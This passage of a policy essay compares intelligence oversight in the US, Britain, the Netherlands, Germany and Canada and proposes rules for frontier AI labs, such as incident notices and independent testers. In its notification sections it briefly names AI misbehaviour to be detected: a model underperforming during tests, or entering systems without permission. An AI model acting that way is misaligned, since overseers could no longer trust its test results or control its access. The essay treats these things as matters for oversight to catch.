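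The government won the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the statute in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, even without a hostile motive. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's views on regulation.

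Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Her worry seems justified, because a lab's refusal to allow mass surveillance is a check on officials who might misuse its models. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse.

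Courts can act quickly when somebody sues. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court within about a month, though the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the other designation. But a company may prefer to negotiate rather than sue, as Anthropic did over the Commerce Department's order in June.

### What could a judge decide about an unreleased model?

A judge is most useful when somebody makes a specific request, the law sets a standard for granting it, and another party has a reason to object.

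| Decision | Suitable for a judge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officials may use a model to analyse Americans' private data | Yes | The request can name the users, purpose and time limit, much like a warrant application |
| Whether a lab must give an inspector logs it has withheld | Yes | Both sides can argue over specific records |
| Whether a government order against a model is lawful | Yes | The lab can challenge the government's evidence |
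| Whether a lab's yearly rules for internal use are adequate | Partly | A judge can assess the rules but needs auditors to find out whether staff follow them |
| Whether a model is safe enough to release | Mostly not | This is a technical prediction, and no settled legal standard exists |
| Whether an executive is secretly misusing a model | Not until someone finds evidence | The executive will not file an application |

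A secret hearing about a model would need an adviser who always argues against the request and has enough technical help to question test results. The adviser should also be able to appeal, because the people the model might harm would not know about the case. An inspector could check a random sample of approved applications against the lab's logs, as Horowitz did with the FBI's files.

In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap without waiting for a hearing, then apply to the FISA court within seven days. A similar rule could let officials use a restricted model during a cyberattack, as long as they kept full logs and stopped if the judge refused approval.

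A judge could not approve every internal use of a lab's AI. The FISA court handled 257 proposed surveillance and search applications in 2025, and a large lab's staff may start more AI tasks than that in an hour.

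## How do other democracies divide intelligence oversight?

American intelligence overseers are independent partly because different parties can control Congress and the presidency. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister or chancellor usually leads the largest party in the lower house, so the politicians who direct the spy agencies may also dominate the committee that oversees them. Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Canada have dealt with this problem in different ways.

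| Body | Who chooses its members | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister nominates them and Parliament votes | Questions the agencies and publishes reports, after the prime minister has checked them for secrets |
| Netherlands: TIB, a three-member review board | The government appoints them from names that parliament puts forward | Can refuse surveillance before it starts |
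| Germany: parliamentary control panel | A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house | Demands reports from the government |
| Germany: Independent Control Council | The panel elects judges whom the heads of two top courts propose | Can refuse foreign surveillance before it starts |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | The cabinet, after the prime minister consults other party leaders | Reads almost any department's records |
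| Canada: committee of parliamentarians (NSICOP) | The cabinet, after the prime minister consults other party leaders | Reads secret records and reports to the prime minister |

### Britain: a committee that depends on the government

Britain's committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. In March 2019 it finished a report on Russian activity in the United Kingdom. The agencies checked the text for secrets, and in October the committee sent it to Boris Johnson, the prime minister, for final clearance. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for an election three weeks later. He cleared it in December, after winning, but the committee had ended with the old Parliament and could not publish it. The government did not set up a new committee until July 2020, so the report stayed secret for nine months after Johnson received it, although nobody had formally refused to release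 it.

The government wanted Chris Grayling, a former cabinet minister, to chair the new committee. The members elect their own chair, and five of the nine were Conservatives. But one of the five, Julian Lewis, stood against Grayling and won with the votes of the four opposition members. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary party the same day and did not readmit him until December. The committee published the Russia report within a week of his election. The report criticised the government for failing to assess whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

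Electing the chair helped the committee against a governing majority, even one as large as Johnson's in the House of Commons. It worked because the governing party had only one more seat than the opposition on the committee, as on the US Senate's intelligence committee, and because Lewis was willing to risk his career.

The committee has also changed legislation. The government proposed to exempt the intelligence services automatically from liability for certain offences abroad. The committee recommended a narrower legal defence, and both Houses agreed to it, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Press Notice* (2025). The notice is the committee's own account of its influence, but the narrower defence is now in the law.

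The most serious recent failure of the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee concerned its own staff. Their office is in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although the committee oversees parts of that department.

| | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Level set after the 2013 reform | 15.1 | £1.84 million |
| 2024–25, after cuts by the Cabinet Office | 9 | £1.425 million |

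Over roughly the same period, annual spending by the organisations the committee oversees rose by £3 billion. The committee said the shortage had at times left it unable to do its statutory job. Shortly before the 2024 election, the deputy prime minister approved 15 extra posts, but officials did not act on the approval before Parliament dissolved. The country then had no committee for 200 days, from 30 May to 16 December 2024.

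In May 2025 the chair, Lord Beamish, publicly accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards around the committee's independence, as The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference* reported. The complaint seems to have helped. In July the committee met the prime minister for the first time in more than ten years. By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff the committee had requested, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). But the Cabinet Office still made that decision, and a later government could cut the budget again.

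The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament has recently gained some say over what other people may read. In February 2026 the House of Commons demanded a set of government papers. The committee agreed a procedure with the Cabinet Office for examining them, and in March it considered a proposed redaction and ordered it, according to the committee's *Press Notice* (2026). This arrangement is useful even when the committee sides with the government, because the people a document might embarrass do not decide alone what to redact.

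### The Netherlands: a refusal that binds

The Dutch TIB (Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden) consists of two members with long experience as judges and one technical expert. If one of the two intelligence services wants to hack a computer or tap a phone, it first needs a minister's permission. The TIB then asks five questions:

- Is the measure necessary?
- Is the harm to people's rights proportionate to the aim?
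- Would a less intrusive method work?
- Is the measure as targeted as possible?
- Does the request meet the formal requirements of the law?

If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service may not go ahead. The FISA court has a similar power. In 2025 the Dutch board reviewed 4,615 requests, about 18 times as many as the FISA court, with about 15 full-time staff. It decided about 96% of them within a week of the minister's approval.

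The TIB's annual report for 2025 also shows what happened after a refusal, which most approval rates leave out. The board refused 206 requests, or 4.5%, up from 159 in 2024. The services later won approval for almost 70% of the refused requests by changing them, for example by targeting fewer people. They either abandoned the other 60, or 1.3% of all requests, or failed to get them approved on a second attempt. The board therefore stopped about one request a week that a minister had already approved. Not every refusal protected somebody's privacy, since the board attributed more than a quarter of its refusals to the civilian service, and about 15% of those to the military one, to carelessness such as missing information.

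In an emergency, a minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once. The TIB reviews the case afterwards and can declare the permission unlawful, in which case the service must destroy what it collected. The services used this procedure for 5.7% of requests in 2023 and 2.9% in 2025, so it has remained an exception. In 2025, the TIB found four cases in which a service had wrongly claimed an emergency. It recorded the breaches but imposed no consequences.

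The services and the government found the board too restrictive for some operations, and parliament passed a temporary act, in force since 1 July 2024, for investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands. For several powers, the act removed the need for the TIB's prior approval. Another body, the CTIVD, instead supervises the operation during and after it, and can make binding decisions. The act also lets ministers appeal against the TIB's refusals to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan.

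The services have used the act less than its critics feared. In 2025 they used it in 70 requests, 1.5% of the total, and the TIB refused three of them. The defence minister appealed against one refusal and won, because the board had misunderstood how much data the minister meant to let the service collect. Appeals can therefore correct mistakes, but the board now writes much longer decisions in case of an appeal, which takes up a lot of its small staff's time.

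The possibility of an appeal may also have made the board more accommodating. In one case, it expected to refuse to extend an operation that had been running for years. To avoid interrupting the operation during a possible appeal, the board suggested that the service apply under the older law instead, and then approved that application. This may have been sensible, since the operation met the older law's requirements, but it is uncomfortable that an overseer helped a service get around the overseer's own objection.

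The board has failed most clearly on bulk interception of internet cables, which mostly collects the data of people who are not suspected of anything. The TIB has doubted for two years that the results justify the intrusion. Meanwhile, the services have tapped more cables, and the temporary act removed the requirement to target the exploratory phase. The TIB's public criticism did reach parliament in May 2026, when Pepijn van Houwelingen quoted it in *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)* (2026) and asked the interior minister what the minister would do about it. His small party had no seat on the parliamentary intelligence committee when the new parliament first met in November 2025, so he depended on what the board had published.

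In the Netherlands, the board's refusals take effect without a vote, which helps limit a governing majority's control over oversight. A government that dislikes the board's decisions has to change the law in public. Parliament may agree to the change, as it did with the 2024 act.

The TIB and the CTIVD now want to merge. They argue that a single overseer could follow an operation from the first request to the deletion of the data. The government plans a new law for 2028. They may well notice more together, since they already need to share findings, but a faction would then have to capture only one body instead of two.

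### Germany: who may sit on the panel?

Germany's parliamentary control panel oversees the three federal intelligence services. The government must inform it about their general activities and about events of special importance, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium (PKGr)* (2025). A single member can demand a meeting and a briefing. If the panel publishes an assessment, any member can publish a dissent. These are strong rights for a minority, but a party must win a seat on the panel to use them.

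Each party nominates its own candidates, who each need a majority of all Bundestag members, currently 316 votes. The Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025) lists the nine people the parties nominated in June 2025. The Bundestag elected the five from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats and one Green. It rejected two candidates from the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, and one from the Left party, which had sat on the panel in earlier years.

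Both parties tried again in May 2026 and failed. The AfD's candidates got 162 and 167 votes and the Left's got 250, according to ZDFheute's *AfD und Linke wieder nicht im Geheimdienst-Ausschuss vertreten*. The only opposition member is still the Green politician Konstantin von Notz.

The empty seats also strengthen the coalition inside the panel, which needs a two-thirds majority of the members present to publish an assessment. The coalition's five members would need opposition support on a panel of nine, but on a panel of six they can publish without it, although von Notz could still attach a dissent.

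Marc Henrichmann, the Christian Democrat who chairs the panel, told Politico that enemies of democracy have no place on it and that candidates must persuade the rest of parliament of their good will. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Henrichmann verteidigt Ausgrenzungen im Geheimdienst-Gremium* (2026) also reports his worry that sensitive information could leak to Russia. This is a serious argument, because one disloyal member could expose an agent. The AfD replies that the majority is preventing it, the largest opposition party, from checking the government. It is hard to design a rule that excludes dangerous parties without also letting a majority exclude any party it finds inconvenient.

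Courts have mostly let parliaments decide who sits on oversight panels. In *Entscheidung v. 18.07.2024* (2024), Bavaria's constitutional court (the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof) rejected the AfD's claim to a seat on the state's panel. The judges declined to examine whether a majority had good reasons for rejecting a candidate, but said the opposition as a whole must have adequate representation. One opposition member out of six looks like weak representation.

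A majority that writes rules to exclude others may later lose control of those rules. In the eastern German state of Saxony-Anhalt, the previous parliament adopted mechanisms to keep the AfD out of intelligence oversight. Manns and Schwab (2026) report in *Vertrauen auf Zeit* that two AfD members now sit on the state's oversight panel and that the party can use those mechanisms itself. The agency the panel oversees classifies the state's AfD as extremist. The Dutch parliamentary committee, the CIVD, avoids votes on membership by giving seats to party leaders. According to the CIVD, its members in November 2025 included Geert Wilders, leader of the far-right PVV.

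The German panel's best-known success came in 2016, when the governing coalition held about 80% of the seats in the Bundestag. The panel examined the search terms that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, used in its surveillance, then publicly criticised the service for spying on government offices in allied countries. The Bundestag then tightened the rules and gave the panel a full-time commissioner to investigate for it.

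Oversight failed in the same affair. The BND had also used search terms supplied by the American NSA, and the government refused to hand over the lists. The G10 Commission, which approves the interception of communications in Germany, sued to see them. In *Verwerfung von Anträgen im Organstreitverfahren bzgl der Herausgabe der sog. NSA-Selektorenlisten* (2016), the constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held that the commission was not the kind of state body that could bring such a suit, and dismissed the case without deciding whether the commission should have the lists. An overseer with a right to information may also need an explicit right to go to court.

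Journalists and a press freedom group had more success when they challenged the BND's power to monitor foreigners abroad. In 2020 the constitutional court struck down much of the law, and the Bundestag responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Its six judges decide in advance whether important foreign surveillance is lawful, and their decisions bind the BND. The judges serve for 12 years, or three normal parliamentary terms, so a new majority cannot quickly replace them. In Germany, the right of affected people to sue in an independent court was therefore the most helpful protection against a governing majority. The judges' long terms may also help, but no hostile government has tested them yet.

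### Canada: one agency that can follow the trail

Canada created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) in 2019 because its older watchdogs could each review only one agency. Canadian police had given the United States inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, and in 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A public inquiry found that several Canadian agencies had been involved and recommended letting their reviewers work together.

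NSIRA can examine national security work in any federal department and is entitled to see almost everything except cabinet secrets. NSICOP, the committee of parliamentarians, is weaker. A minister can withhold some sensitive information from it or stop it from reviewing an ongoing operation, and the prime minister can order it to remove passages from its reports.

In 2024 NSIRA published a review of how officials had handled intelligence on Chinese interference in Canadian politics. By following documents from one department to the next, it found that two important reports never reached the prime minister. It also found that the domestic intelligence service, CSIS, and the public safety department could not reliably track who had received and read their intelligence. A watchdog that could review only CSIS would have seen that the reports were sent out, but not what happened to them afterwards.

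NSIRA can only recommend changes, and it has had trouble getting records. In its early annual reports, it complained of delays at Canada's signals intelligence agency, which also resisted giving NSIRA direct access to its systems. The exception for cabinet secrets is a larger gap in NSIRA's access, because it covers the discussions in which ministers would decide to misuse an agency.

The committee of parliamentarians, NSICOP, had a more public failure. In 2021 the House of Commons demanded uncensored documents about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government offered them to NSICOP instead. Opposition parties rejected the offer because the committee answered to the prime minister, and the Conservatives withdrew their members from it. The government sued the Speaker of the House to keep the documents secret, then dropped the case when it called an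 election.

The parties eventually agreed on a special committee of MPs, with three retired judges to decide what it could publish. The documents came out in February 2024, and the MPs concluded that officials had censored much of the material to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect national security.

NSIRA's right to follow records across departments is the Canadian feature most likely to help oversight when the government has a majority, because ministers cannot hide something by moving it to another office. The evidence is limited, though, because the government had no majority in the House of Commons during either affair. The opposition could not have forced the agreement over the Winnipeg documents if it had been outvoted.

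## What would have to change for this to work on a private AI company?

Canada's review agency can follow a secret document from one department to the next because all the departments belong to the same government. An AI lab, its records and its models are private property. Congress would have to pass laws giving AI overseers most of the rights that intelligence overseers already have, and some of those rights could conflict with the Constitution.

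### How a lab differs from a spy agency

Spy agencies must keep two congressional committees informed of their significant work, but labs have no general duty to tell Congress anything. The closest equivalents are state laws in California and New York, which, according to Kwon and Casper, require large developers to submit quarterly summaries about their internal use of models. These summaries go to state officials, leave out the underlying test data, and are not independently checked. Neither law defines which changes to a model require a new disclosure before the next quarter. A federal law should list the events that require notice, because a lab that only had to report "significant" developments could decide that few qualified.

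Congress also can't threaten to withhold a lab's budget, because the lab's money comes from customers and investors. Escalating fines, like those the government sought against Yahoo, could replace that threat. Congress could also require a lab's chief executive to personally certify each notice, as the heads of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002.

An inspector general can open a CIA file because the government owns it, but the Fourth Amendment protects a private lab's records from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. The court allows surprise inspections in a few heavily regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, but it might not add AI. A safer law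 would let a lab object to a judge before an inspection and forbid it to change or delete the records in the meantime. Labs could also agree to inspections in advance, perhaps as a condition of government contracts.

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A duty to report who used a model, or how it scored on a test, would be easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion on whether the model is dangerous. Confidential reports to an overseer also seem safer from legal challenge than compulsory public statements.

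Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than they look. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation for disclosing a trade secret it promised to keep, but not if the company knew the disclosure rules when it submitted the data. So the law should specify in advance who may see a lab's information and what they may do with it. Labs would still worry that members of Congress might reveal secrets in floor speeches, which only the House or Senate could punish.

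Labs can also influence their overseers in ways the CIA cannot, by lobbying, hiring a committee's former staff and spending money on elections. In August 2025 technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group called Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to spend. The Constitution protects that kind of independent spending, but each chamber of Congress could require the members who see labs' secrets to sell their shares in AI companies and refuse donations from lab executives.

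Another difference is speed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares how much a model's effective compute must grow before each lab retests it. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The threshold was a doubling at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew steadily at, for illustration, tenfold a year, OpenAI would retest every 3.6 months, Anthropic every 7.2 and Google DeepMind every 9.3. OpenAI would complete about three rounds of tests for each annual intelligence bill Congress passed, so notices need to be tied to the models' development rather than the budget calendar.

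### Staff who can test a model

Legislators who are only briefed on a model may be no better able to evaluate it than Jay Rockefeller was to evaluate the surveillance programme. They need staff who can run the model themselves, choose their own tests and notice when it seems to be underperforming. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but it could put a new testing team in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The president nominates the GAO's head but cannot dismiss them.

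The main expense would be staff. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that testing a model takes much less computing power than training one, but that the few experts who can do it well command industry salaries. If Congress assigned eight testers to each of about five frontier labs, at a total of $500,000 a year per tester, it would spend $20 million a year. That is a fifth of what Khan says a draft House bill implied for the federal testing centre.

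Many of these experts will have worked at the labs, and some will want to go back. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. These would make hiring harder, but a tester who hopes to join a lab next year has a reason to go easy on it.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has overseen a secret technology run largely by contractors before. In 1946 it created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency in charge of both nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and a joint committee to watch it. The committee had nine members from each chamber, with at most five of each nine from one party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes how its powers grew:

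- From 1946 the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and all bills on atomic energy went to it.
- From 1951 the AEC had to give it 30 days' notice before sharing secret data with other countries. Congress later added more kinds of decisions and could block them.
- From 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty to inform it about atomic energy, and other agencies had to answer its questions.
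- From 1963 the AEC needed authorising legislation, which the committee wrote, for all its activities.

The committee averaged about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees only 10. It could also use the AEC's personnel and facilities.

Congress later gave the intelligence committees the same right to be "fully and currently informed", so that right alone doesn't explain the joint committee's success. The joint committee seems to have succeeded more because it insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending, and because the AEC needed its support. When Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, withheld information in the 1950s, the committee fiercely opposed him, and in 1958 he declined another term. The committee's senators confirmed his successor only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the AEC. Congress has no comparable power over the chief executive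 of a private AI lab.

The government also owned the AEC's plants, although contractors ran them. In the mid-1960s the AEC had about 7,000 employees, and its contractors had several times as many. The committee could get information about the contractors' work from the AEC. No government agency owns the labs' data centres or directs their work, so Congress would have to get its information from the companies or put inspectors inside them.

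The committee kept what it learned from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had been on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he found out how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. He was shocked by how close the committee was to the AEC and the Pentagon, and particularly by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear programme. In 1974 Congress passed Symington's bill requiring the committee's members to report to both chambers every year, as the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) records.

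Common Cause, a public advocacy group campaigning against the committee, called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. The committee's history gives the charge some support. From late 1949 its members urged a cautious AEC to expand, and they later started projects that the president opposed. Members of both parties generally believed in nuclear power, so balancing the parties did not provide a sceptic. The committee promoted nuclear power more from conviction than because the industry controlled it. That may be worse, since rules against bribery and lobbying do nothing about sincere belief. Congress abolished the committee in August 1977, after public concern about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons had grown.

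Secrecy was a concern too. In about 1954, the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* argued against a similar committee for intelligence, pointing out that members of the atomic energy committee had just told the press about the hydrogen bomb. The agency had an interest in avoiding closer oversight, but the disclosure did happen.

An AI committee could copy the early notice and the large staff without the monopoly on information. Congress could reserve seats for members of the judiciary and consumer protection committees, who have less reason to promote the industry. The committee could not copy the power to block decisions, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. Congress can still require notice and a waiting period, which gives it time to pass one.

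### Four events that should trigger notice

A notification law for labs could start with four kinds of events. Nobody has tested these deadlines, and Congress could reasonably choose others.

| Event | Deadline | What the lab reports |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a listed capability, or effective compute has doubled since the last notice | 72 hours after the lab finds out | Test results and current safeguards |
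| Staff start using a model for real work, or the lab gives it wider permissions | 7 days before | Who will use it, for what, and with how much computing power |
| A serious incident | 24 hours after discovery, with a full account within 15 days | What happened, who is affected, and what the lab has done |
| A named person gets a model with its safeguards removed | 24 hours after access begins | The person's name, the purpose, who approved it, and when access ends |

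The capability list should include skills well short of catastrophic ones. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a large gap between the level at which developers must report a capability and the level at which they must stop work. Otherwise the first notice could arrive too late to discuss.

A company should give notice before it starts using a model internally, as Stix and colleagues also recommend. Staff may come to rely on an experimental model gradually, so the law needs to define the start of internal use in a way that an inspector can check. It could require notice before anyone outside the training team uses the model, or before the model can edit the company's main code, whichever comes first.

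The law would also need a concrete definition of a reportable incident. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but four years later the term still had no settled definition. An AI law could list the main cases, such as a model entering a computer system without permission, someone copying its weights, or anyone switching off its monitoring. A first notice within 24 hours would be quicker than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours, but it could be short and tentative.

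The rule about named persons is aimed most directly at a faction. It would cover a chief executive, a board member, a government official or an outside contractor. Safety researchers use unrestricted models all the time, so the lab could report their access in a weekly list, but a request from an executive or official should always get its own notice.

### Who can check, speak and block?

The lab should send each notice to all its recipients at once, so that no official can delay it the way the Ukraine complaint was delayed in 2019. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence warnings. As of 1979, the National Security Agency ran an automated network that delivered these messages to every recipient at the same time. In the system's first year, the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under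 one hour.

| Body | What it can check | Whom it may tell | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's inspector general | Logs, staff and records of computing power | The congressional committee, without the lab's consent | One person's access to an unrestricted model, for 7 days |
| A congressional AI committee and its testers | The model itself, over a connection that records its use | Both chambers, through the senior member of either party | Nothing |
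| The federal testing centre | The model itself | The commerce secretary and the committee | Nothing, but the secretary could stop a model for 14 days |
| A federal court | Evidence from both sides | The public, after removing secrets | Can extend or cancel a stop |

All four kinds of notice would go to the inspector general and the committee. The testing centre would receive the notices about capabilities, internal use and incidents, but not the names of people with unrestricted access. If a president's own staff were among those people, a notice to the executive branch could warn the staff that the lab had reported them.

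The committee's senior member from either party should be able to order a test or inform the rest of Congress without the other's agreement. A lab that wanted to protect a trade secret could ask a judge to restrict publication, but not to keep the information from the committee. The commerce secretary would have to send the committee the reasons for any stop on the day it began. A 14-day limit on stops without a judge's approval would have forced the Commerce Department to justify its 18-day controls on Anthropic's models to a judge or lift them sooner.

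Suppose a chief executive asks an engineer for an unrestricted copy of a new model and uses it to look for damaging material about a senator. The lab would have 24 hours to report the executive's name and purpose. If the executive ordered the engineer to keep quiet, the inspector could check the logs for the access. Comparing the logs with the lab's total computing use would help if the executive were running thousands of copies. But one person's questions would use too few chips to stand out, so the engineer would have to be willing to report the request. The law should therefore protect employees who go straight to the inspector or the committee.

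### How published proposals compare

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the overseer much more power. In her proposal, the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Congress creates a board of technical experts with the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. The project's technical teams must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at four points:

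1. before the main training run
2. before further training that refines the model
3. before internal use
4. before giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

The project can continue only if a supermajority of the board approves. Any worried member of the technical staff can have a training run halted immediately, but keeping it paused for longer requires approval from increasingly senior people.

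The supermajority rule makes it much harder for a faction to capture enough of the board to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one. Suppose the board has five members, four must approve, and a faction has an independent 30% chance of capturing each. Its chance of capturing at least four, enough to approve a model, is about 3%, while its chance of capturing at least two, enough to block one, is about 47%. Both numbers would change if the president could dismiss members, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* he probably could, because the board would make binding decisions.

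Requiring approval before training also seems harder to justify for a private lab than for the government's own project. Several labs would seek approval at once, and delaying one could help its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal's scope, so the board might approve a model as safe without considering whose orders it would follow.

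Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that before deploying an advanced system, developers would have to give an Energy Department programme detailed information about it, including its training data and weights. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or even nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that worries that AI could cause human extinction, supports the bill but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. Kwon and Casper add that officials could request a model's code and weights but would first need to know which company to investigate.

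In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals eight days apart. Khan compares them mainly on whether the government could stop a model.

| Proposal | When outsiders would examine a model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | At four points, from before training onwards | The board; the president could also halt training |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Before deployment | A developer that had not disclosed could not deploy |
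| OpenAI | Before release, with periodic assessments that include internal use | Nobody but the developer |
| Anthropic | When the developer wants to deploy it | The government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests |

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline for testing it. Khan objects that the safeguard would be weakest when testers were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. That seems fair for a release, but a missed deadline matters less for internal use if inspectors are already inside the lab and can keep checking after that use begins.

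### Could the government misuse what it learns?

Notifying Congress about a powerful model also lets officials know which lab to approach if they want to use it. This objection is serious because the government has misused its relationships with private companies before, including in the secret collection of telegrams and the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic. A president who knew exactly what every lab had could make more precise demands.

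Keeping the government ignorant doesn't seem realistic. Federal officials already buy the labs' models, test some new ones before release and employ people who used to work at the labs. The notices would give the executive branch some new information, but they would matter more to the opposition party, which now depends on briefings and leaks. For example, if an official persuaded a lab to remove a model's safeguards, senior members of both parties would learn the official's name within a day.

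The law can also limit what the government receives. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is risky because the Energy Department could end up with the weights and everything else it needs to run the models. It would be safer to leave the weights at the lab and let testers work over a recorded connection. Congress could also forbid officials to use a notice to seek a contract or punish a lab, and let the lab sue if they do.

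These protections would do little against a president who openly ordered a lab to cooperate and had support from both parties. Republicans and Democrats on the atomic energy committee mostly wanted the same reactors and bombs, and members of an AI committee might come to want the same models as the president. Congress could require each lab to publish how many people had used its models without safeguards that year, and how many of them were government officials. Those totals would reveal no technical secrets, but journalists and voters could ask why if the number of officials suddenly rose.

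## Which combination of overseers resists capture by one faction?

A notice about an unreleased model helps only if someone who receives it is free to act on it. Every kind of overseer has failed at some point, but different kinds have mostly failed to resist different factions, and the six tests help explain why.

| Test | Full committees | Gang of Eight | Inspector general | Independent board (PCLOB) | FISA court |
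|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Party leaders | Nobody; seats come with leadership posts | The president, with Senate consent | The president, with Senate consent | The Chief Justice |
| Who can remove it? | The Speaker, in the House | Each party, by changing leaders; the Speaker, for the two House committee members | The president | The president, while an appeal is pending | Congress, by impeachment |
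| Where does its information come from? | Agency briefings and records | Briefings the president approves | The agency's files and staff | Agency files and staff | Government applications, sometimes outside advisers |
| Who pays for it? | Congress | Congress | Congress | Congress | Congress |
| Who may speak? | A majority can report to the chamber | Members can object in private | The inspector, mostly through the agency's head | The board, if it has a quorum | Judges, once officials declassify their rulings |
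| Can it block? | No | No | No | No | Yes, if a request reaches it |

None of these bodies has much authority over AI labs now. The ratings in the next table are judgements about how well each kind would resist capture by one faction if Congress gave it access to the labs. Most are based on one or two episodes.

| | A lab's executives | The president's circle | A party holding Congress and the White House | A security agency |
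|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full committees | Fair: executives can't remove members, but the atomic energy committee came to share its industry's aims | Fair: the Senate's Russia inquiry stayed bipartisan, but the House's didn't | Weak: the administration explained the boat strikes' legal basis only to Republican senators | Fair: the Senate exposed the CIA's interrogations, but took almost six years |
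| Gang of Eight | Weak: Rockefeller couldn't judge a technical programme without advisers | Weak: the White House decided what members heard about surveillance | Fair: the opposition always has four seats, but none of the eight heard about the Venezuela raid beforehand | Weak: Pelosi couldn't prove what the CIA had told her |
| Inspector general | Strong, if executives can't dismiss the inspector: Helgerson outlasted Hayden's inquiry | Weak: Trump dismissed 17 in a day | Weak: the Senate confirmed a replacement within eight months | Strong: Helgerson documented abuses while most of Congress knew nothing |
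| Independent board | Fair: the PCLOB can read secret files, but OpenAI's board gave in to staff and Microsoft | Weak: Trump removed three of the PCLOB's four members | Weak: the limit on party seats didn't save the Democrats | Fair: the PCLOB rejected the agencies' claims about phone records, but only after a leak |
| Court | Fair: a judge made Yahoo obey, but somebody has to bring a case | Strong: Judge Lin ruled against the government, and Trump couldn't dismiss her | Fair: a majority can narrow a court's powers, as the Dutch parliament did to the TIB | Fair: four judges missed the FBI's errors about Carter Page, but the court later demanded changes |

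The court's strong rating is a little too high, since other judges upheld a second Pentagon measure against Anthropic. Still, an inspector and a court work well together, because the inspector can find evidence that would never reach a judge, and the judge can act against a president who could dismiss the inspector. No overseer rates better than fair against a party that controls both Congress and the White House.

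### Patrols and alarms

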